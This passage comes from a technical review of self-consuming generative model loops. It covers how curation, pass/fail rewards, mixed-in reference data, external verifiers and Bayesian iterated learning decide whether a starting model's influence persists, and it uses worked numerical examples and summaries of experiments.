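This can break a tie in average reward. Suppose that all raters give A a weight of 2, while half of them give B a weight of 4 and the other half give it a weight of 1. The average of the logarithms is the same for A and B, so their average rewards are equal, but B's average weight is 2.5. In a very large pool, B's odds against A therefore grow by 25 percent in every generation. If they start at 1:3, B overtakes A after five generations. An output that divides raters can thus displace one that everybody likes moderately. In a pool of two, B loses this advantage because A and B each win half of their direct comparisons.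 Zhao and colleagues leave open whether the limit theorem extends to small pools when disagreement varies between outputs.

### Pass/fail rewards create ties by design

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a checker typically gives a correct answer a reward of 1 and an incorrect one a reward of 0. All correct answers are then tied, even if they differ in method or style. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that infinitely many distributions therefore achieve the maximum average reward. For example, a model that always gives the same correct answer scores as well as one that gives a wide variety of correct answers.

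Adding a KL penalty selects one of these distributions. As β approaches zero, the optimum approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the original model conditioned on passing the check. Of all distributions that always pass, the filtered model has the smallest KL divergence from the original model. In his example, the original model gives five possible outputs probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25. Only the first three pass, and the filtered model gives them 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36, which keeps the ratios among them unchanged.

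Ferbach and colleagues' loop also converges to the filtered model when the reward is pass/fail. In very large pools, t rounds of curation correspond to β = 1/t, so running the loop forever has the same effect as letting β go to zero. The tie objection does not apply here, because the ties come from the definition of the reward and no finer measurement would remove them. The starting model's preferences among correct answers should remain in the limit.

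Actual reinforcement learning may not preserve these ratios. Dymetman points out that a neural network usually cannot represent the filtered model exactly, so training can only produce an approximation. He compares two approximations in the five-output example. One passes 93 percent of the time and is at a total variation distance of only 0.07 from the filtered model. The other passes 98 percent of the time but gives 88 percent of its probability to a single output, so its distance is 0.54. When β is small enough, the second scores higher on the objective, because a small gain in the pass rate outweighs a large loss of variety. Dymetman argues that lowering β therefore drives real models towards a few correct outputs, and he illustrates this with a toy model that generates sequences step by step.

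*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the loss of variety to the goal of maximising average reward itself. The KL penalty merely works against this pressure and needs careful tuning to do so. A small calculation shows how maximising the average can favour an early leader even among tied outputs. Give each output an adjustable score z, and make its probability proportional to e^z. Gradient ascent, which repeatedly takes small steps in the direction that raises the average reward fastest, changes each score at the rate

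p(x) · (r(x) − average reward)

While C still has some probability, A and B are both better than average. From Start 1, A's score rises three times as fast as B's at first because A is three times as common, so the ratio of A to B grows instead of staying at 3:1. Without a penalty, the model very slowly approaches producing only A. From Start 2, it approaches producing only B. The starting model therefore matters even more than in the curated loop. Retraining on selected outputs by exact imitation conserves the ratio, but reward-based training does not always do so.

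### Ferbach and colleagues' experiments

In 2024, Ferbach and colleagues illustrated their theory with small generators. In each setting, they began with a model trained on real data and varied the reward or the use of real data, but not the starting model. The experiments therefore test whether selection concentrates outputs on high rewards, but not the ratio between outputs with equal reward.

The first experiment used points in a plane that formed eight Gaussian (bell-shaped) clusters. The generator was a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into data step by step. All points within a distance of 1 from the centre of one cluster received the same, highest reward, and the reward fell outside that disc. The set of points tied for the highest reward therefore had positive probability, as the limit theorem requires. The first of five training iterations used 5,000 real points.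 In each later iteration, the model generated 10,000 points, pairwise comparisons kept 5,000 of them, and the next model trained on those. The outputs collapsed onto the favoured cluster. According to the theorem, the exact limit would be the original bell curve cut off at the edge of the disc and rescaled. A similar experiment used two crescent-shaped groups of points, with a classifier's probability for one crescent as the reward, and ended with only that crescent.

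For natural images, Ferbach and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They trained the first generator on its 50,000 training images, then in each round generated 50,000 new images and kept 2,500 for retraining. The rewards came from an image classifier with 92.39 percent test accuracy. When the reward was five times the classifier's probability that an image showed an aeroplane, aeroplanes came to dominate the generated images within ten rounds. The Fréchet inception distance, a common measure of how much generated images differ from real ones, rose sharply. Ferbach and colleagues attribute the rise mostly to the unequal class proportions and not to worse images, because precision, which reflects how realistic individual images are, improved.

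A further experiment rewarded the classifier's confidence in its best guess, whichever of the ten classes that was. The class proportions became more and more unequal over the rounds, but they stayed roughly equal when real images made up two-thirds of the training data. Three independent runs with this reward produced similar curves, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Ferbach and colleagues attribute the growing inequality to the classifier, whose confidence differs systematically between classes. The classes would be expected to keep their initial proportions if their rewards were equal, but repeated selection turned small differences in reward into visible differences in proportion.

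## When does outside data make the loop forget its starting model?

A loop that mixes reference data into every generation can reach the same long-run outcome from every starting model. Whether it does depends on the reference data's share of the mix, how strongly selection works against them, and whether they contain the outputs in question. If the starting model supplies the reference data, it still influences the outcome through them.

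Without selection, each new model is a mixture of the reference data, with share alpha, and the previous model. Two loops with the same reference data differ only in the previous model, so the distance between them is multiplied by 1 − alpha in each generation, and both approach p_ref. With alpha = 0.1, the distance of 0.4 between Start 1 and Start 2 falls to 0.14 after ten generations. Any positive alpha is enough to make the loop forget its starting model, provided that each model reproduces its training distribution exactly. Selection can counteract this by pushing the models apart, as it did in the closed loop, where the distance between them grew from 0.4 to 0.5.

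### Selection stretches distances and mixing shrinks them

Zhao and colleagues prove that one round of curation with K candidates multiplies the distance between two models by at most K. If two models are a distance d apart, there is a way to draw one output from each so that the two outputs match with probability 1 − d. If K pairs of candidates are drawn this way, all K pairs match with probability at least 1 − Kd. A judge who sees the same candidates from both models can make the same choice for both, so the kept outputs differ with probability at most Kd.

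Mixing then replaces a share alpha of both training sets with the same data, which multiplies the distance by 1 − alpha. Together,

distance after one generation ≤ K · (1 − alpha) · distance before

The update is a contraction if K(1 − alpha) is below 1, or equivalently if alpha exceeds (K − 1)/K. The loop then has a single fixed point and approaches it from every starting model. This condition requires more than 50 percent reference data for pools of two, more than 75 percent for pools of four, and more than 90 percent for pools of ten. With pools of four and 90 percent reference data, each generation reduces the distance to the fixed point to at most 40 percent of its previous value, so after five generations at most about 1 percent of the initial distance remains.

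This guarantee needs no limit on the size of the rewards, and it allows for noisy raters if the noise has the same distribution for every output. But at such high shares, the loop forgets its start largely by copying the reference data. For example, if the reference data contain A, B and C in equal parts, the judge's preference for A and B has hardly any effect with pools of four and alpha = 0.9. Both starts in the running example then lead to shares of about 0.339 for A, 0.339 for B and 0.322 for C.

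Zhao and colleagues' condition is sufficient but not necessary. Curation stretches distances by a factor of nearly K only when a rare output wins almost every comparison it enters. In the running example, the best weight is only twice the worst, and a direct calculation shows that pools of four stretch distances by a factor of at most 1.6, so an alpha above 37.5 percent is enough for a contraction. Wei and colleagues derive a limit on the stretching that depends on the range of the rewards instead of the pool size. When no weight is more than twice another, their limit is 16 for every K, which guarantees a contraction only when alpha is above about 94 percent. This improves on Zhao and colleagues' condition only for pools of more than 16.

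Zhao and colleagues leave open whether the loop converges when alpha is at or below (K − 1)/K. For a learner that counts outputs in finite training sets, the Ergodic Theorem does guarantee the same long-run odds from every starting model at any positive alpha, as long as the reference data contain every output, but it does not limit how long the starting model can matter.

### Very large pools need much less reference data

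As K grows, the threshold of (K − 1)/K approaches 100 percent, so the contraction argument fails for very large pools. Zhao and colleagues instead measure distance with the Hilbert projective metric. The distance between two models p and q is log(M/m), where M and m are the largest and smallest values of the ratio p(x)/q(x). Between Start 1 and Start 2, the ratios for A, B and C are 3, 1/3 and 1, so the distance is log 9, or about 2.20.

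When selection in a very large pool updates both models, each output's weight cancels out of the ratio p(x)/q(x), and the models' average weights scale every ratio by the same factor. Selection therefore doesn't change the Hilbert distance between the models. Adding the same reference data to both models moves every ratio towards 1, which reduces the distance, so even a small alpha can make the loop forget its starting model.

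The proof requires the ratio p_0(x)/p_ref(x) to have an upper limit, so the reference data must cover the starting model's outputs. If the best outputs also have positive probability in the reference data, any alpha above zero is enough. If they are too rare for that, alpha must exceed a minimum. For example, suppose the weights in the reference data range from 1 to 2, with a density that falls linearly to zero at 2. Zhao and colleagues' condition then requires alpha to be above 25 percent.

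The starting model's influence fades slowly when alpha is small. When the reference data contains equal parts of A, B and C, the total variation distance between the loops from Start 1 and Start 2 changes as follows.

| Generation | alpha = 0.2 | alpha = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.356 | 0.440 |
| 5 | 0.192 | 0.476 |
| Later change | falls by about 15% per generation | halves about every 103 generations |

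With 1 percent reference data, the total variation distance between the two models is larger after five generations than at the start, although the Hilbert distance has fallen throughout. Someone who tracks total variation, even for several generations, can therefore wrongly conclude that the starting model has a permanent effect.

The known threshold rises with K for finite pools but almost disappears for infinitely large ones, and these results are hard to reconcile. Zhao and colleagues suspect that larger pools actually make the loop more robust, and they list the true dependence on K as an open problem.

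### The limit depends on where the reference data come from

When the loop has a single limit, that limit still depends on the reference data. For very large pools, Zhao and colleagues give a formula:

p_*(x) = alpha · p_ref(x) / (1 − (1 − alpha) · e^r(x) / W_*)

W_* is the average weight of the final model, and its value follows from the requirement that the probabilities add up to one. The starting model does not appear in the formula. Since A and B have the same reward, the formula multiplies their shares in the reference data by the same factor, so their final ratio equals their ratio in p_ref. The same holds for tied outputs in smaller pools, at any fixed point, if both are present in the reference data.

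If p_ref is the starting model, that ratio again equals the starting ratio. The table shows the limits for very large pools, with alpha = 0.2 in every row except the first.

| Reference data | Limit from Start 1: A, B, C | Limit from Start 2: A, B, C | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.750, 0.250, 0 | 0.250, 0.750, 0 | 0.500 |
| Equal parts of A, B and C | 0.442, 0.442, 0.116 | 0.442, 0.442, 0.116 | 0 |
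| Outputs of the starting model | 0.699, 0.233, 0.068 | 0.233, 0.699, 0.068 | 0.466 |
| Only C | 0.450, 0.150, 0.400 | 0.150, 0.450, 0.400 | 0.300 |

A loop that begins at Start 1 but uses Start 2's outputs as its reference data ends at 0.233, 0.699 and 0.068, exactly where Start 2 ends with its own outputs. The starting model therefore has a lasting effect only through the reference data it supplies, which every later generation is trained on.

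This distinction matters for preference training, where developers commonly hold a model close to its original version. Ferbach and colleagues analyse a loop of this kind, with p_ref = p_0, and show that the average weight stays above its initial value while the model remains near its start. The KL divergence from the starting model never exceeds

−log(1 − lambda · (K − 1))

provided that lambda is below 1/(K − 1), which is the same condition as alpha above (K − 1)/K. With pools of four and 90 percent reference data, the limit is about 0.41. Ferbach and colleagues do not prove that the loop converges, which Zhao and colleagues later did under the same condition. Both results describe stability, but when p_ref = p_0 a stable loop is one that preserves the character of its first model.

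Outside data can also fail to erase the starting model's influence if they omit some of its outputs, as the last row of the table shows. There, the reference data contain only C, so they add nothing to A or B, and selection multiplies both shares by the same factor. A therefore remains three times as common as B from Start 1, even though a fifth of every training set comes from outside. This case violates Zhao and colleagues' requirement that the reference data cover the starting model's outputs.

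This example also bears on their open question about smaller pools. With four candidates and a large enough difference in reward between C and the other two outputs, the starting ratio persists at any alpha below 75 percent. A guarantee that covers all rewards and all reference sources therefore cannot start at a lower alpha than theirs. Above 75 percent, A and B disappear and both starting models end up producing only C, even though the judge prefers A and B. A guarantee that holds at a lower alpha would need an assumption about the rewards or the contents of the reference data.

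Reference data also reduce the effect of tiny differences in reward. In the closed loop, raising B's weight from 2 to 2.02 is enough to make B take over. When alpha is 0.2 and the reference data contain equal parts of A, B and C, the same increase raises B's final share only from 0.442 to 0.455. For finite pools above the threshold, Zhao and colleagues prove a limit on such changes that holds in every generation. With pools of four and 90 percent reference data, an error of 0.01 in the rewards can move the model by at most about 0.002 in total variation.

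The reference data that makes the loop stable also leaves it producing less of what the judge prefers. In the running example, the final average weight is 2 without reference data, 1.93 when the starting model supplies a fifth of the data, and 1.88 when that fifth contains equal parts of A, B and C.

In the loop that Wei and colleagues study, users' preferences change along with the model, but a large enough share of reference data still leads to the same combination of model and preferences from every starting point. They therefore look for the cheapest combination of reference data and alpha that preserves a chosen level of diversity in the limit. They can't solve this problem exactly because the limit has no formula. Instead, they replace the diversity requirement with a stricter one that is linear in the reference distribution, and solve a linear program for each candidate value of alpha.

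### Some guarantees hold only near the best fit

The results so far assume that a model can reproduce any training distribution. *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* drops this assumption for loops without selection. Its models have a fixed set of adjustable parameters and can only approximate the real data. The best fit is the setting of those parameters that gives the real data the highest likelihood. If the training algorithm finds this setting exactly, further rounds on real data and the model's own outputs leave it unchanged. The theorem concerns what happens when the first model is slightly off. The loop returns to the best fit if the first model is close enough to it and

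lambda · (1 + L·ε/a) < 1/2

Here lambda is the amount of synthetic data per unit of real data, and ε is the distance between the best-fit model and the real data. The constant a measures how sharply the likelihood peaks at the best fit, and L limits how much the curvature of the log-likelihood varies between data points. Even if ε is zero, lambda must be below 1/2, so real data must make up more than two-thirds of the training set.

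The guarantee is local, covering only starting models within some neighbourhood of the best fit, and the theorem does not give the size of that neighbourhood. Neural networks can have many local optima, and the theorem assumes that each round of training moves to the one nearest the previous model. A loop that starts far from the best fit could therefore settle elsewhere. If models reproduced their data exactly, any positive share of real data would be enough to make the loop forget any starting model, so the restriction comes from the models' limits and the local search rather than from mixing in real data.

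Ferbach and colleagues extend the theorem to larger shares of synthetic data. If L·ε is less than a, their condition is

lambda < a / (2·L·ε)

When L·ε/a is 0.1, the original theorem allows about 31 percent synthetic data and the extension about 83 percent. A model family that fits the real data better can thus be trained on more of its own outputs. But the first model still has to be within some unspecified distance of the best fit.

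A second theorem in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* covers finite training sets. It divides the remaining error into a part from the starting model, which shrinks by a constant factor in each generation, and a part from sampling and imperfect optimisation, which does not disappear. The loop therefore stays near the best fit without settling on it exactly.

The accompanying experiments used CIFAR-10 and a set of face images at 64 by 64 pixels. Each round further trained the previous model on all the real images plus a varying number of generated ones. A diffusion model called EDM remained stable on CIFAR-10 even with equal numbers of real and generated images. On the faces, it was stable only with fewer than half as many generated images as real ones. With generated images alone, quality deteriorated on both datasets. These runs all began with well-trained models,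 so they support the local guarantee but do not test distant starts.

Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, extend the analysis to networks of models that train on one another's outputs. They assume that a fixed point exists and, as in earlier work, prove convergence only for starting models close to it. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) instead uses a contraction argument for two interacting models and proves that they converge when the shares of real data exceed a threshold.

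### A verifier can replace the reference data

Outside information can also enter a loop without any outside examples. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a loop in which an external verifier, such as a person or a stronger model, accepts or rejects each synthetic example. After the first generation, the model trains only on accepted examples. The paper analyses linear regression, where the loop ends at the verifier's belief about the correct answer, whatever the first estimate was.

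The model predicts a number y from inputs x, using a list of coefficients θ. The verifier has its own estimate of these coefficients, θ_c, which Yi and colleagues call its knowledge center. It accepts an example if y is close enough to the value θ_c predicts. It returns only yes or no and never reveals θ_c.

A one-number example shows how these answers move the model. Suppose the verifier's central value is 0 and it accepts anything between −1 and 1. The current model produces values that scatter around 1 with a standard deviation of 1. Values above 1 fail the check and most values below 1 pass, so the accepted values average about 0.28. The next model's outputs scatter around 0.28, and the accepted ones average about 0.08. A model that began at −1 would similarly approach 0 from below.

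If the verifier accepted everything between −3 and 3 instead, the average would move only from 1 to about 0.94 in the first round, but it would still end at 0. This agrees with Yi and colleagues' general result that a stricter verifier speeds up convergence without changing where the loop ends. They prove that

E‖θ_k − θ_c‖² ≤ ρ^(2k) · E‖θ_0 − θ_c‖² + sampling error

where θ_k is the estimate after k rounds and ρ is a constant below 1. The first term contains all the influence of the starting estimate, and it disappears geometrically. The sampling error disappears too if the number of accepted examples grows without limit. Without a verifier, ρ would be 1 and the start would never fade, because each round would on average reproduce the previous estimate.

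The model therefore learns the verifier's errors. If θ_c is slightly wrong, training can bring the model closer to the truth for some rounds, mainly by removing noise from the first estimate, but further rounds can then stop helping or make the model worse. Yi and colleagues simulated 60 rounds with a biased verifier, increasing the sample size from 100 to 5,500, and the estimate converged to θ_c instead of the true coefficients.

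An external verifier erases the starting model's influence only on properties that affect the verifier's decisions. In the regression model, any departure from θ_c changes which examples pass, and that change always pushes the next estimate back toward θ_c. In the closed loop with a fixed judge, the starting ratio of A to B persists forever because a pass/fail check that accepts both does not push the ratio in either direction.

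Yi and colleagues' image experiment had more mixed results. They trained a generator of handwritten digits on only 500 real images, then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own outputs. In each round, a verifier trained on real images kept the 10 percent of outputs that looked most realistic for each digit. With a verifier trained on 60,000 real images, the Fréchet inception distance (lower is better) improved quickly and then levelled off, reaching 21.17 at best. A generator trained directly on all 60,000 images scored 17.56. With weaker verifiers, the distance levelled off earlier or got worse.

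Yi and colleagues attribute the plateau partly to the verifier, which disproportionately rejected the kinds of digits that were harder to generate, and partly to training the first generator on only 500 images, which limited the variety of its output. If they are right about the 500 images, some of the starting model's influence lasted through 40 rounds of verification. That would fit the closed loop, where selection cannot restore what the first model never produces. This problem does not arise in the regression model, because random noise gives every possible value of y some chance of appearing.

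Yi and colleagues also tested a small language model, SmolLM2-135M, on news summaries. In each of 15 rounds, they kept the one-eighth of its summaries that overlapped most with human-written ones. Performance rose and then stabilised, whereas without filtering it stayed around its initial level. The plateau is consistent with convergence to a fixed point, but this result alone cannot show that other starting models would converge to the same point. They caution that their theory assumes one correct set of coefficients, and that language may have no single true model for a loop to approach.

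## When does the loop end at the learner's own biases instead?

A learner's own biases can erase the starting model's influence, just as outside data can by pulling every generation towards the same distribution. If every generation begins with the same biases and learns from a limited amount of data, the first model's influence fades and the learning process determines the long-run odds of each outcome. This result comes from research on how languages change. It applies to loops that train each model afresh, but not necessarily to loops in which each model continues its predecessor's training.

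### Why Bayesian learners converge to their prior

In iterated learning, each learner sees data from the previous learner, forms a hypothesis about what produced them, and uses that hypothesis to produce data for the next learner. In the study of language, the hypothesis is a language and the data are utterances. In a self-consuming loop, the hypothesis is an output distribution and the data are a training set.

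Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, assume that learners follow Bayes' rule. Each learner starts with a prior P(h), which is the probability it assigns to hypothesis h before seeing any data. The data d turn this into a posterior:

P(h | d) = P(d | h) · P(h) / P(d)

Here P(d | h) is the probability that a learner with hypothesis h produces the data d, and P(d) is that probability averaged over the prior. A learner needs more evidence to adopt a hypothesis with a low prior. The prior thus represents all of the learner's biases, whether from innate constraints, limited memory or the learning algorithm. After seeing the data, the learner samples from the posterior, meaning it picks one hypothesis at random according to the posterior probabilities.

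The proof has two steps. First, suppose that the previous learner's hypothesis already follows the prior. That learner then produces the data d with probability P(d), and the next learner adopts h with probability

Σ_d P(h | d) · P(d) = Σ_d P(d | h) · P(h) = P(h)

because the probabilities P(d | h) add up to one over all possible data. The prior therefore reproduces itself. Second, by the Ergodic Theorem, the chain approaches the prior from every start, unless some hypotheses cannot be reached from others or the chain cycles through them in a fixed order. Griffiths and Kalish explain the result intuitively: the first data enter the chain only once, but the prior affects every learner.

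This convergence is in how often each hypothesis appears across many chains. A single chain keeps moving between hypotheses, and a learner late in the chain may well hold an unlikely one, but the first learner's hypothesis no longer affects the chance of that.

### A chain with two hypotheses

Suppose that all learners give hypothesis 1 a prior of 0.7 and hypothesis 2 a prior of 0.3. Each learner passes on one observation, which points to the learner's own hypothesis 90 percent of the time. An observation that points to hypothesis 1 raises its probability to 0.63/0.66, or about 0.955. An observation that points to hypothesis 2 lowers it to 0.07/0.34, or about 0.206. A learner whose predecessor held hypothesis 1 therefore adopts it too with probability

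0.9 · 0.955 + 0.1 · 0.206 ≈ 0.880

A learner whose predecessor held hypothesis 2 moves to hypothesis 1 with probability

0.1 · 0.955 + 0.9 · 0.206 ≈ 0.281

The difference between these probabilities, about 0.60, is the fraction of the starting model's influence that carries over from each generation to the next. About 8 percent of it is left after five generations and 0.6 percent after ten.

If learners pass on more observations, the limit is still 0.7 and 0.3, but the chain takes longer to reach it.

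| Observations per generation | Influence surviving one generation | Influence surviving ten generations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.9% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 88.7% | 30% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 98% |

With ten observations, the starting model's influence halves only about every 320 generations. Training sets for language models are far larger, so even where this influence must eventually disappear, it might still be visible for as long as anyone runs the loop.

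A prior also changes the fate of the count-based learner, whose losses through drift are permanent. Suppose that this learner adds one imaginary example each of A, B and C to every training set of 100 outputs. This corresponds to a Bayesian prior that treats all possible combinations of shares as equally likely. Averaged over many runs, an output's new share is

(100 · previous share + 1) / 103

The imaginary examples therefore affect the average shares as reference data with an alpha of about 3 percent would. The average shares from Start 1 and Start 2 begin 0.4 apart. This gap halves about every 23 generations, and each output's average share approaches one third.

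Without the imaginary examples, the gap never closes, because a model that produces only A is a sink, Griffiths and Kalish's term for a state that a chain can enter but never leave. The two-hypothesis chain would also have sinks if observations always identified the true hypothesis, because every learner would then copy the first one's hypothesis.

### Learners that pick the most probable hypothesis

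The result changes if learners always adopt the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability. This matters for machine learning because, as Griffiths and Kalish note, training a neural network by gradient descent can amount to choosing a hypothesis this way.

In the two-hypothesis example, these learners always follow the observation, because even an observation for hypothesis 2 outweighs the prior. Each learner adopts its predecessor's hypothesis with probability 0.9, whichever one it is. The prior of 0.7 has no effect on the long-run odds, which are 50:50. In each generation, 80 percent of the starting point's remaining influence survives. The table shows the probability that a learner holds hypothesis 1.

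| Generations after the first learner | Sampling, start at 1 | Sampling, start at 2 | Most probable, start at 1 | Most probable, start at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.880 | 0.281 | 0.900 | 0.100 |
| 5 | 0.723 | 0.646 | 0.664 | 0.336 |
| 10 | 0.702 | 0.696 | 0.554 | 0.446 |
| Limit | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The same rule can also exaggerate a bias. Suppose half of all observations fit both hypotheses equally well. A learner who receives one of these always adopts hypothesis 1, because it has the higher prior. By Griffiths and Kalish's formula, learners then hold hypothesis 1 about 92 percent of the time in the long run. This figure is the same for every prior between 0.5 and 0.9, so a slight bias has the same long-run effect as a strong one. *Innateness and culture in the evolution of language* (Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths, 2007) also shows that cultural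 transmission can magnify weak biases.

In a larger simulation by Griffiths and Kalish, learners could exaggerate their prior bias while losing the starting language only slowly. The prior gave half of the probability to four compositional languages, in which parts of an utterance correspond to parts of its meaning, and half to 256 languages that matched utterances to meanings arbitrarily. When learners sampled a language according to its posterior probability, the languages appeared about as often as the prior predicted, regardless of the amount of data. When learners instead chose the most probable language after one or two utterances, their bias quickly restricted the outcome to compositional languages. But switching from one compositional language to another required errors in production, so a particular language could persist for many generations.

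Evidence from human learners also suggests caution about predicting the long-run outcome from individual biases. Ferdinand, Kirby and Smith (2017), in *The cognitive roots of regularization in language*, measured how 512 people simplified patterns in word use or in draws of coloured marbles, then used a model of cultural transmission to predict what would happen over several generations. They found that the effects of individual biases could become more complex under transmission, and concluded that these biases do not match the long-run outcome one to one.

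### How a chain can keep its first hypothesis

The convergence result assumes that every learner receives the same amount of data. Chazelle and Wang (2016), in *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning*, prove that a slow increase can preserve the initial hypothesis indefinitely, even though all learners share the same prior. For a finite list of n hypotheses, any given learner has a probability of at least 1 − ε of holding the initial one if generation t receives

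m_t = (4/d²) · ln(n · t / (ε · p))

observations. Here p is the prior probability of the initial hypothesis, and d measures how much its data differ from those of the most similar alternative. A hypothesis thus needs more data if learners are biased against it or can easily confuse it with another.

In the two-hypothesis example, d² is 0.64. To preserve hypothesis 2 with at least 90 percent probability, the formula requires 27 observations in the first generation, 41 in the tenth and 70 in the thousandth. Logarithmic growth is enough because the chance of adopting the wrong hypothesis falls exponentially with the number of observations, which keeps the sum of these chances over infinitely many generations below ε.

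Continuous hypotheses are harder to preserve because small errors can build up. For bell-shaped distributions, Chazelle and Wang prove that growth slightly faster than linear is enough, much like the earlier result for repeatedly fitted bell curves. If learners pick their teachers at random, growth slightly faster than logarithmic is enough.

### Chains of people and language models

In laboratory experiments with chains of people, the starting data have been lost, as the theory predicts. Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky (2007), in *Iterated Learning*, confirmed that the chains converge to the learners' biases when people learn the relationship between two quantities. Chazelle and Wang describe an experiment of this kind that began with 20 points scattered around a falling line. Each participant reproduced the points from memory for the next participant, and after nine rounds the points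 followed a rising line. Chains that started with a random cloud of points also ended with a rising line.

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, applied the method to GPT-4. In one task, they told GPT-4 a man's current age and asked it to predict how long he would live. They then drew a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan and asked again. They ran 100 chains of 12 rounds for each task. GPT-4's answers depended on its existing knowledge as well as the age in the prompt, so the final predictions should reflect its prior for human lifespans.

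In two types of task, the chains started from several different values. For coin flips, they started with a probability of heads of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, and most final estimates were close to 0 or 1. For cause and effect, Zhu and Griffiths started 25 chains from each of four combinations of causal strengths. By their statistical test, the answers stopped changing systematically after seven rounds when the cause promoted the effect and after eight when it prevented it. For other tasks, the estimated number of rounds ranged from two for lifespans to eleven for films' box-office earnings.

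The test checked whether the distribution of answers had settled, and Zhu and Griffiths do not report a separate comparison between chains with different starting values. The other tasks had only one starting value each, such as a lifespan of 150 years. A move away from that value shows that its influence weakened, but not that another starting value would have led to the same distribution. GPT-4's weights also stayed fixed, so every round used the same learner, as the theorem requires. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what happens when training changes the learner.

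In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained a new model in each generation. They used two language models, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, each with about seven billion parameters, and ran every condition for ten generations with five random seeds. In each generation, the latest model generated 50,000 continuations of 50-token prompts. They then fine-tuned the original base model on this text for three epochs to get the next model.

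The experiment compared two starting collections of 50,000 passages. One contained natural text, and the other contained text from an artificial grammar with regular sentence structures and no irregular word forms. The outcome measure was compositionality, defined here as the correlation between differences in sentence structure and differences in meaning. Without filtering, the LLaMA-2 chains scored as follows.

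| Generation | Natural text | Artificial grammar | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting text | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.02 |

The two kinds of chain had nearly converged by generation 10. The remaining gap is small compared with the range of 0.29 to 0.33 that Guo and colleagues report for five unfiltered runs. With Mistral, both kinds of chain ended at 0.34. These results are direct evidence that language models trained afresh can lose a difference in their starting data.

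This result does not show that the chains would produce the same text, because two distributions can have the same compositionality score and differ in other ways. The chains had also not finished changing. One of Guo and colleagues' estimates puts 95 percent of the convergence at generation 17, and another puts full convergence at generations 25 to 30. The role of the starting text is also unclear. In the algorithm as written, the unmodified base model generates the first synthetic text, and no model trains on the starting passages. Those passages might have influenced the chains through the prompts, but Guo and colleagues do not explain where the prompts came from.

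Two variations in the experiment fit the broader theory. With only 5,000 passages per generation, Guo and colleagues reported convergence at generation 15, consistent with the prediction that chains with less data forget faster. Filtering by quality also changed the outcome. Compositionality at generation 10 was 0.48 when the training data included only the 70 percent of passages that a larger model scored highest for coherence and usable information. It was 0.33 with a random 70 percent, about the same as with no filtering.

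Guo and colleagues describe the link to Bayesian learning as a structural correspondence, not a mathematical equivalence. No one has proven that fine-tuning approximates sampling from a posterior. Guo and colleagues cite Ferdinand and colleagues as evidence that similar dynamics arise in non-Bayesian learners trained by gradient methods, but Ferdinand and colleagues' experiment tested people.

### When the learner inherits its predecessor's weights

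The theorem requires the same prior in every generation. Guo and colleagues met this condition as closely as they could by fine-tuning the same base model in each generation. They did this to separate the effects of the data from changes that build up in the weights. They did not test fine-tuning from the previous generation's model.

The base model can have a permanent influence even when each generation is trained afresh. If every generation starts from the same base model, replacing that model changes the prior throughout the loop. This resembles a loop that uses its first model's outputs as reference data. Guo and colleagues' results for two base models hint at such an effect. Both chains began with the same natural text, but after ten generations the exponent that describes how steeply word frequencies fall was 0.82 for LLaMA-2 and 0.86 for Mistral. Mistral's value was outside the range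 of the LLaMA-2 runs, which was 0.80 to 0.84. The difference could also mean that Mistral was changing more slowly towards the same endpoint.

Fine-tuning from the predecessor removes the fixed prior. Suppose each learner in the two-hypothesis example takes its predecessor's posterior as its own prior. The predecessor draws a hypothesis from that same posterior and uses it to generate the observation. By the calculation in the convergence proof, the learner's average belief after the observation equals its belief before it. The belief in hypothesis 1 is therefore a martingale, like an output's share under drift, and the first learner's belief has a lasting effect on the outcome. Runs end at hypothesis 1 in 70 percent of cases when that belief is 0.7, and in 30 percent when it is 0.3.

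If the learner instead estimates the shares of two outputs, and starts with a belief equivalent to having seen six examples of A and four of B, this process is exactly the Pólya urn. An ideal Bayesian learner that starts from its predecessor's posterior has in effect kept all the earlier data, even if the developer deleted them.

Neural networks are not ideal Bayesian learners, and new training can overwrite what earlier training taught them. Inherited weights can therefore preserve the starting model's influence, but they don't guarantee it. Zhu and Griffiths mention seeded iterated learning, a method that deliberately uses this inheritance. Each round begins with teacher and student copies of the current network instead of a new network. In experiments, the network kept much of the language structure from its initial training while adapting to a specific task. Inherited weights may also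 make it easier for traits to pass from one model to the next through generated data.

Chazelle and Wang point to a similar effect in people. The experiment with the falling line fails if one person plays every learner in turn, because that person remembers the earlier rounds.

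## What persists when the model judges its own outputs?

A model trained by rewarding its own most probable answers loses its initial uncertainty but tends to keep the same most probable answers. A 2026 theorem proves that the effect of the initial uncertainty fades exponentially. In the simplest version of the loop, the outcome still depends on the starting model, because two models that start with different most probable answers each end up always giving their own. Real networks are less predictable because training on one problem also changes their answers to others. This can correct an answer that was initially wrong, or lead the model to give the same meaningless answer to every problem.

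### How self-rewarding training works

Developers often train a separate reward model on human preferences and then freeze it. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) argued that human ability may limit such a reward model and that, once frozen, it cannot improve while the language model trains. They had the language model grade its own answers instead.

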